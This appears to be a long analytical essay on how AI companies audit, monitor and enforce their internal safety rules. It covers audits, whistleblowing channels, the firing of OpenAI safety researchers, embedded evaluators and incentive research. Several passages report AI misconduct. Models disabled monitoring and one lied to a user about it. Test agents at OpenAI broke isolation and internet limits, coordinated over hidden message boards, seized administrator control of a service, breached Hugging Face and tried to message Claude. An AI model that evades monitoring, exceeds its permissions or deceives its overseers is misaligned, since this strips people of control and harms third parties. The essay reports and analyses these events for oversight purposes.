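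| Layer | What auditors would check | How fast findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are valid and safeguards block harmful output | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring, incident response, protection of weights | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release gates, escalation, powers to override | Slowest | Low |

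Audits of the model examine the danger most directly, but they need scarce specialists, and their findings can become obsolete when someone discovers a new way around a safeguard. They also can't show whether a thief could copy the weights. Ordinary security auditors already have many of the skills needed to audit the system layer. As companies rely less on models being too weak to do harm and more on the controls around them, Gomez and colleagues expect audits of the system and governance layers to provide broader and more durable coverage.

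A company could employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in doing both, with a chief audit executive inside the company and outside specialists brought in as needed. In-house staff can handle the most sensitive material, which limits leaks, while the specialists add expertise and credibility. None of these arrangements guarantees independence. An audit chief whose budget the chief executive controls has reason to soften criticism, particularly in a young company that its founders still run.

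How often to audit is harder to settle. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an auditor who visits once a year could miss the preparations for two or three releases. Auditors can return every quarter or after important changes, or use software to check some controls continuously. More frequent audits take time from the safety staff who run the tests. A sensible plan would check fast-changing controls often and the board's procedures perhaps once a year.

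How much auditors can establish depends on their access. Policies and organisation charts show how the company intends to work. Internal reports and system documents show how it has tried to carry out those intentions, and interviews and incident records show whether people follow the procedures. Auditors also need logs, code and test results to check what people tell them. An auditor who sees only policies and organisation charts could confirm that a release gate exists without learning that three teams bypassed it.

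### Outside reviews of compliance

A company can also ask outsiders to check whether it follows its own rules. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this kind of review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the rules are good enough to control the risk.

Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer things they have not told senior management. But staff may also censor themselves, and a reviewer who misses a problem creates false confidence. Security is another concern, since one study they cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

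The reviewer's method matters because much of a frontier safety framework is open to interpretation. Working directly from the text takes little effort but leaves words like "sufficiently" undefined. The reviewer can instead turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check whether each is in place, or into a list of processes and rate how mature each one is. For a promise to keep model weights secure, one control might be that two people must approve every request to copy them. To write the list together, the company and the reviewer have to agree in advance on what the promise requires. If the company writes the list alone, it can choose the controls it already has.

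A review also needs consequences. The least demanding version of the review that Homewood and colleagues describe delays nothing if the company doesn't comply. The most comprehensive version delays certain development or deployment decisions until the company complies in key areas, but even that version would take place only every 12 months.

Few AI companies have committed to such reviews. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, had done so, and Anthropic's current policy still provides for a procedural review about once a year. Alphabet and Meta, as listed companies, have internal auditors, but those auditors haven't necessarily examined compliance with a frontier safety framework. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any internal or external assurance covered such compliance, and no developer appears to have published an audit of it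 since.

Most outside checks have not examined whether staff follow internal policies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. METR (2026) reviewed a section of an Anthropic Risk Report on the danger of automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the published report afterwards. The review was a useful check on the company's reasoning, but it would not have shown the board whether engineers were following the access rules.

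### Recording everything

Anthropic aims to log all its critical AI development work, a goal it describes as moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. Inspectors would then have complete records and would not have to sample. AI would search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". The company wants to prevent the theft or sabotage of its models and to be sure that no person or model has manipulated their training.

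The target date is 1 January 2027. When Anthropic updated its roadmap on 19 October 2026, the goal was still open, and none of the 12 progress entries covered it. A related project had advanced further. Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all the text its models produce and receive internally, as part of an attempt to verify that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The system has caught one harmless glitch. Such signatures could help show whether someone has altered a record, but not whether the recorded work was safe.

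Software that monitors all activity still needs a way to select what people should review. Suppose it examines 100,000 work sessions a week, of which ten deserve investigation. If it flags nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, investigators receive about 109 alerts, of which 100 are false. They may be able to handle that many. At ten times the false-alarm rate, they would have to question about 1,000 innocent colleagues a week, and would probably stop reading the alerts instead.

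Staff also have reasonable objections to being monitored. Engineers who know that software scans all their messages may stop putting doubts in writing, which are some of the best evidence an auditor could find. Logs that show who opened which document could expose the author of an anonymous complaint. A single archive of a company's critical work would also be worth stealing. Anthropic could reduce these risks by limiting the archive to technical actions, such as copying weights or changing training data, and by requiring someone outside the security team to approve any search for a named employee.

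AI agents do not have the same claim to privacy as staff, but some have interfered with monitoring. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* mentions that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about having done so. At Anthropic, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. A company can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence of good behaviour unless it also tests whether the monitor detects bad behaviour.

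### Following a report at Anthropic

If an Anthropic engineer believes that a team has dropped a safeguard described in the latest Risk Report without recording the change, she can report it under the company's noncompliance policy. Reports go through a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX, and she can stay anonymous. She can use her own computer and log in later to answer questions.

A case manager handles the report, which goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns the officer's own behaviour, it goes to Anthropic's president instead. The board receives updates on noncompliance. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) names the officer as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. It finds that research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use the channel.

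AIWI stresses that the reporting policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct and violations of law under separate policies, which it had not published when AIWI wrote. The February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy therefore reduced what staff can report under the reporting policy, because it turned many commitments into recommendations or goals. An engineer who thinks a safeguard is too weak may have no breach to report, but one who can show that the company quietly abandoned the safeguard can report a breach of the scaling policy's rule on departures from Risk Reports.

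The reporting channel is not independent of management. The officer who receives a complaint about a deployment may have approved it, and it isn't always obvious whether the complaint is about a team's conduct or the officer's own. The president, Daniela Amodei, is a founder and the chief executive's sister. Unless directors see the original reports, they depend on executives to tell them how serious the complaints are. Anthropic could fix much of this by automatically sending a copy of every report to a director who does not work for the company, or to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

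Anonymity also has limits. If only four people knew that a team had dropped the safeguard, the officer can probably guess who reported it. Anyone considering a report will want to know what happened to the last person who made one.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, which examined the incident from outside.

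*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, describes an investigation that OpenAI opened after a leak. On 1 September the technology news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped with METR's investigation. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

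OpenAI maintains that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI does not dismiss anyone for doing so. The leaders also said they agreed with the researchers that frontier models' behaviour needs to stay open to monitoring.

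The researchers deny sharing confidential information. All three had argued inside the company against model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning, or for closer work with outside safety groups. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about a related proposal, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says the company told him he had communicated improperly with METR but never said how. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Wang says the reason she heard for her firing was her access to an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove that access almost a year earlier. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

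Outsiders can't settle this from the public evidence. OpenAI has not published the details of the violations, and it may have good reasons, including the privacy of the people involved. A company also has to be able to dismiss employees who leak its secrets, even if they work on safety. But the researchers say they never received a written explanation either. If that is right, their former colleagues can't work out which conduct to avoid.

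That uncertainty could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Suppose ten people see a violation and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The company then has an 89 per cent chance of hearing about it. If fear halves each person's chance of reporting, the company's chance falls to 65 per cent. With only two witnesses, the same halving lowers it from 36 to 19 per cent. Fear therefore reduces the chance of a report proportionally more when there are few witnesses, and usually few people know how carefully a team tested a model.

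The only evidence of an actual effect comes from the researchers. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and he wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Nobody has published a count of reports before and after October, and a drop would be hard to interpret because it could mean more fear or fewer problems. Reports also achieve little unless someone acts on them, which was also a problem with warnings by OpenAI staff before the July attack.

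At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until there was independent oversight, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems and records, who can in principle both inspect and receive complaints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model.

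Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to go further by bringing evaluators into the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has carried out a large part of its pledge. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". The six-member team has company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information,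 such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access for evaluators at Anthropic, with METR alone in the top tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish.

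Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, which removes some of the uncertainty that Korbak complained about. But the Journal reports that employees are not supposed to share some kinds of information with METR, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks. The researchers OpenAI dismissed had been worried about a change in architecture that would hide more of a model's reasoning. If Anthropic made such a change, METR might see the effects in its tests before anyone could explain the cause.

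OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

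The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked for a broader survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that the agreed scope is smaller. All three dismissed researchers also object that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI calls this a first phase. It has preliminarily agreed with METR on a broader assessment of its monitoring and plans a longer one with Transluce in early 2027.

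The rules on talking to staff are likely to matter most for finding violations. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, but an employee who wants to say that her manager skipped a test would first have to let the company know she was talking.

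If an employee did speak to Apollo, Apollo could publish what she said only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell its readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't tell them what she said.

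## Penalties, rewards and belief in the rules

A team may skip a safety test even if it expects inspectors to catch it, if nothing happens to teams that get caught. A company can penalise teams that break its safety rules, reward teams that follow them, or try to convince staff that the rules are worth following.

### How large a penalty has to be

A purely self-interested team complies with a rule when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from breaking it. *Why and How Do Employees Break and Bend Confidential Information Protection Rules?* applies the same logic to repeated violations. In theory, people keep breaking rules until the gain from one more violation equals the extra penalty multiplied by its likelihood.

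Suppose skipping a test saves a team 10 days. If the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the team must lose more than 200 days as a penalty (10 ÷ 0.05). If it is 50 per cent, the penalty need only exceed 20 days. If the company also makes a team it catches run the test, the team loses the 10 days it saved, so the additional penalty need only exceed 190 days in the first case and 10 in the second.

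Few companies have a believable penalty as bad as losing 200 days. Cancelling the team's launch might qualify, but the executives who would have to do it usually want the launch too. If the harshest penalty that staff take seriously is only as bad as losing 40 days, inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of violations to deter this kind.

A penalty also deters staff only if they expect the company to impose it. If inspectors catch half of all violations but executives penalise only one in five of the teams caught, the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, and the penalty must exceed 100 days to deter a violation. Executives will be most tempted to excuse a team whose product the company badly needs, and such a team often has the most to gain from skipping a test.

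Penalties can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. If a team has broken a rule and faces a 5 per cent chance of a 300-day penalty, its expected penalty is 15 days. If it cares only about its own interests, it will confess only if the penalty for confessing is below 15 days. A company that wants to hear about mistakes therefore has to treat teams that come forward much more leniently than those it catches.

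Studies have generally found that deterrence has only a small effect on behaviour. The psychologist Tom Tyler reviews many of them in *Reducing corporate criminality* (2014). In research on American drug use, people's estimates of their chance of arrest and punishment explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in use. A study of nursing home executives found no significant relationship between their views of the risk and whether they followed the law. But Tyler also notes that authorities often spend too little on surveillance to make the risk credible, and that nobody knows how much fraud companies would commit if they faced no risk. An AI company can watch its own computers much more closely than the police can watch drug users, so penalties may work better in an AI company than these studies suggest.

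### Rewarding what is easy to count

Rewards have a different weakness. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. A bonus for the measured tasks also draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

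With one measurable task and one unmeasurable task, such as meeting launch dates and testing carefully, the best bonus rate for the measurable task is

(B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × c)

B₁ is the value to the company of an extra hour of launch work, B₂ is the value of an extra hour of testing, and k is the testing time lost for each extra hour of launch work. The denominator reduces the bonus when workers dislike risk (r), when luck affects the measure (σ²) and when extra effort quickly becomes more burdensome (c).

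Suppose an hour of launch work is worth $100 to the company and an hour of careful testing is worth $150. If a bonus produces ten more hours of launch work, and eight of those hours would otherwise have gone to testing, k is 0.8 and the numerator of the formula is 100 − 0.8 × 150, or −20. The company loses $200 of value over those ten hours, before paying the bonus. If only four of the ten hours would have gone to testing, the numerator is 40 and some bonus makes sense.

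But a company seldom knows k or B₂, because it can't measure careful testing well. Holmström and Milgrom found that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus if people will do a reasonable amount of careful work without the bonus. They also recommended giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. An AI company could pay its product managers a bonus for meeting launch dates, give evaluators no share of it, and let someone outside the product division decide the evaluators' promotions.

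Paying evaluators for the number of dangers they find would cause the opposite problem, since they could earn more by reporting trivial ones. It might work better for the company to hold back part of a bonus for a year and pay it only if outsiders have not found a serious problem that a competent test should have caught. This would still depend partly on luck, because outsiders may never look for one.

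AI developers appear to have published very little about how safety work affects pay or promotion. Microsoft, which develops its own models and sells access to OpenAI's, announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress towards its security plans and milestones. That gives executives a financial reason to care about security, but it can be easier to meet a milestone than to achieve its purpose. Many AI company employees also own shares, which tend to rise in value when products sell well. Deadlines can push staff towards launching a product, just as a bonus can. OpenAI's evaluators, for example, had about a week to test GPT-4o before its launch.

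### Following rules that nobody enforces

Instead of changing what teams gain or lose, a developer can give them reasons to follow the rules even when nobody would know if they broke them. Tyler calls rules legitimate when people believe that those in charge are entitled to make them and that others ought to obey. He and Steven Blader compared legitimacy with penalties and rewards in *Can Businesses Effectively Regulate Employee Conduct?* (2005).

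Their first study was a survey of 540 employees at one division of a multinational bank. According to Blader and Tyler's account for NYU Stern, respondents had on average worked there for 13 years and earned $84,000. They reported how often they followed their supervisor's policies, and how often they followed policies when nobody would know. They also reported how much attention supervisors paid to whether employees followed rules, and how much it would hurt them to be caught breaking one.

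Tyler's *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* (2009) gives these results for the bank:

| What employees reported doing | Effect of legitimacy | Effect of expected gain or loss | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with rules | 0.28 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Accepting rules voluntarily | 0.37 | 0.06 | 14% |
| Helpful work beyond what the job requires | 0.29 | 0.06 | 9% |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. Employees whose belief in the rules' legitimacy was one standard deviation higher reported complying 0.28 standard deviations more than others who expected the same gains and losses. The effects of expected gain or loss were too small to distinguish from zero. Tyler reports a similar pattern among 209 law enforcement agents.

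Legitimacy clearly did better in this comparison, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Tyler's *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (2005) cites an estimate that incentives account for about 10 per cent of the variation in employees' behaviour as a sign that incentives have limited influence. By that standard, the influence of legitimacy is also limited.

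The survey questions may also make the connection look stronger than it is. One statement used to measure legitimacy was "Disobeying one's supervisor is seldom justified." Someone who agrees with that will probably also report obeying their supervisor, so part of the result may come from asking nearly the same question twice.

The second study was larger and less favourable to the theory. It covered 4,430 employees across the United States and 831 supervisors, according to the Institute for PR's *Employee Rule Adherence*. This time, employees who expected supervisors to notice their behaviour did report following the rules more. For ordinary compliance, detection and penalties together had more influence than legitimacy and shared values. Legitimacy and shared values still mattered more for following rules voluntarily and for not breaking them. Supervisors rated some of the employees, which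 partly addresses the concern that people rate their own conduct too favourably.

Some evidence comes from police records rather than self-reports. In an Australian study that Tyler describes, 3.3 per cent of drunk drivers who saw the law as highly legitimate were arrested again within two years, compared with 15.6 per cent of those who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how heavily they drank, so the records can't show that changing drivers' opinions of the law would have changed how they drove.

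If legitimacy matters, a company can build it without changing what the rules require. Tyler finds that employees' views of legitimacy depend heavily on whether they think decisions are neutral and consistent and whether managers treat them with respect. He cites a study of multinational companies in which subsidiaries' willingness to accept headquarters' strategic decisions depended partly on how fair they thought the procedures were. In an AI company, a team might accept a delayed launch more readily if reviewers heard its evidence first, explained their decision, and had recently delayed a project the chief executive liked.

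The Institute for PR draws a stronger conclusion, advising managers to reduce or eliminate monitoring because it can undermine people's own motivation to follow rules. This is poor advice for protecting a model's weights, though it may be good for rules on office supplies. If 99 per cent of a company's 2,000 employees would follow a rule unobserved, 20 would not, and it takes only one person to steal the weights. Tyler himself writes that values and incentives explain behaviour better together than separately. He also acknowledges that some laws are worth enforcing even when they conflict with the values of the people subject to them, as with school desegregation in the American South.

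### Having a code and enforcing it

Many companies try to give staff shared values by writing a code of ethics. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart and colleagues, 2010) is a meta-analysis of studies of unethical decisions at work. According to *Effective, but not all the time*, a later experimental paper on how to design codes, the meta-analysis found that having a code was associated with worse ethical intentions and behaviour, while enforcing one was associated with better behaviour.

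Companies may adopt codes after a scandal, when behaviour is already poor, so the first finding does not mean that writing a code makes people behave badly. But an unenforced code could do harm if staff take it as proof that management only cares about appearances. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argues that internal compliance programmes may be largely window-dressing. American law often reduces a company's liability if it has an "effective" programme, so a company can benefit from a programme whether or not it changes anyone's conduct.

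A dissertation at the University of Maryland, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, also combined earlier studies and found that codes themselves helped, as did enforcement and support from top management. The two analyses disagree about codes but agree about enforcement. *Good apples in good barrels* notes, however, that the evidence for enforcement comes from a limited number of studies.

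That paper's main finding is that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement may work partly by showing careful employees that the company is serious about its written rules, and it may have less effect on the careless employees it is meant to deter. If an AI company quietly overlooks a violation, its most reliable staff could then become less cooperative.

### How the Forest Service made rangers agree

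Herbert Kaufman's *The Forest Ranger* (1960) describes an organisation that relied heavily on conviction. The US Forest Service had about 800 ranger districts spread across the country. Each ranger worked far from headquarters, dealt with local ranchers and loggers who wanted favours, and made decisions that nobody else saw. Kaufman studied five rangers closely and found that they generally did what headquarters wanted, although he had expected such an agency's policy to split into hundreds of local ones.

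The Service began by recruiting mainly from forestry schools, whose graduates had already learned much the same methods and chosen a hard outdoor life over better pay. New foresters trained on the job under experienced ones, and the Service filled senior posts by promoting its own people, so an ambitious ranger had good reason to adopt his superiors' outlook. It also moved rangers often. A ranger who expected to leave in a few years was less likely to side with local ranchers, and the Service was the one community he kept with each move. Uniforms and shared customs strengthened the attachment. By the time rangers ran their own districts, many wanted to do what the manual required.

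Headquarters relied on close control as well as belief in the rules. Rangers followed a very detailed manual, recorded their working days in diaries, and received regular visits from inspectors. Kaufman's study can't separate the effect of shared identity from the effect of this checking, and he had no comparable agency that used only one of them. But he could show how the two worked together. A ranger who agreed with the rules was unlikely to falsify his diary, and an inspector could use the diary to find honest misunderstandings.

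Kaufman warned that people with the same training and outlook might be slow to notice when the organisation needed to change. In the 1970s, environmental groups challenged the Service's practice of clear-cutting, or felling every tree in an area. In 1975 an appeal court ruled against the Service in a case about a forest in West Virginia, and Congress rewrote the law the following year. Foresters who had all learned to see clear-cutting as sound practice may have found it hard to take the objections seriously, although commercial pressure to sell timber would also explain their resistance.

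An AI company that hires people who share its view of AI's dangers may get similar loyalty and similar blind spots. These employees may also share its belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier, which makes a rushed launch easier to accept. Evaluators need to be willing to say that the company is wrong. Moving them between product teams every year or two, as the Service moved its rangers, could keep them from becoming too loyal to one team, but not from becoming too loyal to the company.

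### Staff who doubt the danger

Raymond Arnold thinks AI companies underestimate how much depends on what their employees believe. In *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* (2023), he considers a plan in which a developer uses weaker AI to help make stronger AI safe, and stops if the next model would be too dangerous. The plan works only if the company is able to stop.

Arnold argues that employees who don't believe in the risk will try to get around safety procedures, or meet their literal requirements without serving their purpose. If the company pauses work, they can also leave and continue it for a less careful competitor. Penalties do little to prevent this, because a researcher with a job offer elsewhere can avoid most of them. He adds that engineers have often had to put up with procedures that achieve nothing, so a company has to give them good reason to think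 its own are different.

A pause also creates ordinary management problems. Employees with nothing to do may fear for their jobs and press for work to resume, and managers may put off talking to them because the conversation is awkward. Arnold recommends deciding in advance what people will do during a pause and telling them, which is sensible even when staff fully accept the danger.

Arnold's evidence is weaker than his argument. He looked at hospitals that tried to copy the safety record of nuclear aircraft carriers, and found a report from Genesis Health System, an Iowa-based organization that served five hospitals. A graph in the report showed that serious safety events fell greatly over eight years of changes to management and culture. Arnold infers that an AI company expecting dangerous models within eight years should start changing now.

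The report comes from the organisation that was claiming success, and Arnold admits he does not know exactly what its measure means or whether to believe it. He does not compare the hospital with similar ones that made no changes, so the fall could reflect better equipment or a general trend. It could also reflect staff recording fewer events. A hospital with disappointing results would have been less likely to publish a graph. Even if the improvement was real, one case can't show that eight years is typical or that employees' beliefs caused the improvement.

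Arnold also spoke to a former worker at a biology laboratory, who described staff making the least safety effort they could get away with while leaders tried to get the laboratory into the lowest category of safety requirements. This is one person's account, but it suggests that leaders can weaken the rules too, and that employees watch what they do. The argument about doubting staff leaves this out.

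### When the company relaxes its own rule

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for rewriting the policy. The company had often been unable to tell whether a model had passed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the safeguards the old policy required at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.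 Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would defeat the purpose.

The case for not pausing alone is a collective-action argument. One company bears the losses from stopping, while the danger depends on what all of them do. The argument's strength depends on how competitors respond. In an invented example, five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, that chance falls to about 7.8 per cent, a considerable benefit. But if the other four take over its customers and staff, and the risk from each rises to 2.5 per cent, the chance of at least one catastrophe returns to about 9.6 per cent.

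Anthropic's argument therefore holds only if its stopping would make competitors more dangerous than they would otherwise be, or if its work while continuing, such as safety research, would reduce the risk from everyone else. Both are possible, but a company that wants to continue has an interest in believing them. The new condition also weakens the promise when it is most needed, because a developer in a close race is under the greatest pressure to accept a dangerous model. Arnold's plan required an indefinite pause to be a real possibility at every step, whether or not a competitor was close behind.

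Anthropic says that its earlier requirements forced teams to treat safeguards as conditions of a launch, as the company had hoped. To meet the standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, teams developed increasingly accurate classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025. It also says that it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic is assessing its own policy, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the usefulness of binding requirements in an announcement that removed some of them.

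Anthropic hopes the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will put similar pressure on teams, but it can miss a goal without delaying a launch.

Research on legitimacy gives some reason to expect Anthropic's policy change to affect staff. Tyler argues that employees become less committed to rules that senior managers do not support. But Anthropic made the change openly and explained why, which is fairer to staff than leaving a promise in place and ignoring it. Some employees may also have stopped believing that the company would ever pause, and may respect a weaker promise more if they expect the company to keep it.

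No public evidence shows which effect was larger. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a survey of staff opinion before and after the change, or figures on how many safety staff left because of it. A more revealing measure would be how often teams asked for exceptions to the remaining rules. A product manager who is about to lose a customer to a competitor can now use the company's own argument with her safety reviewer, saying that a delay would make things worse because the competitor will sell the customer something less safe.

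## How OpenAI's safety rules failed before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Months before OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported on them in late September 2026 in an article that DT Next republished.

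The employees told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that the company had dismissed them or acted too slowly. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. In the reported reply, the spokesperson did not dispute that the exchange took place.

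The emails show that executives knew some staff were worried about monitoring. It is less clear whether acting on their concerns would have prevented the attack, because the Times article does not date the emails or name the models or tests involved. The claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous employees, and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. Employees also said that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, but it is unclear whether either received the emails.

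### Missed chances to stop the tests

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. The research model did most of the damage. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI left off safeguards that it uses for customers. It meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but its technical report on the incident shows that staff saw agents break both restrictions well before the attack.

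| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI has described no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service | Staff shut the service down and rebuilt it, and tests restarted on 7 July |
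| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had breached its systems | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face, then went public on 21 July |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, only four days after the tests restarted.

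The most direct chance to prevent the attack came in June, when the responders had already traced the suspicious activity to a particular hacking test but decided to let the test continue. OpenAI has not published their reasons. They may have thought the odd behaviour meant the test was working as intended, but that is a guess.

By 5 July, two groups inside OpenAI had seen agents using a message board. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July incident did not know the board existed or why it mattered. They treated the incident as a fault in one service, repaired the service and reported the flaw to the software's developer. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but agents had created another by 8 July. OpenAI has not explained why these leaders did not hear about the earlier sightings.

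OpenAI's account of the discovery also differs from the one in California's lawsuit. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, its own alert came first. It then contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies compared findings. In both accounts, OpenAI found out roughly a week after the attack.

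### How much outsiders have checked

Almost all of this chronology comes from OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check, but it covers the agents' conduct, not the staff's. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. In his summary, Greenblatt lists topics that the agreement with OpenAI did not cover, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

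OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, no removal was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that in some of its judgement calls it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. The August reports were incomplete even on the agents' behaviour. In September, another group of engineers and researchers described further misconduct, including attempts by OpenAI's agents to message Anthropic's Claude.

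The LessWrong review *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. This makes it hard to tell whether the on-call staff in June misunderstood what they saw, lacked the authority to stop the test or felt pressure to keep it going. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report also omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents.

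OpenAI published two slightly different statements on the same day about how far staff were at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, says that they "should" have.

### Whether any rule covered the tests

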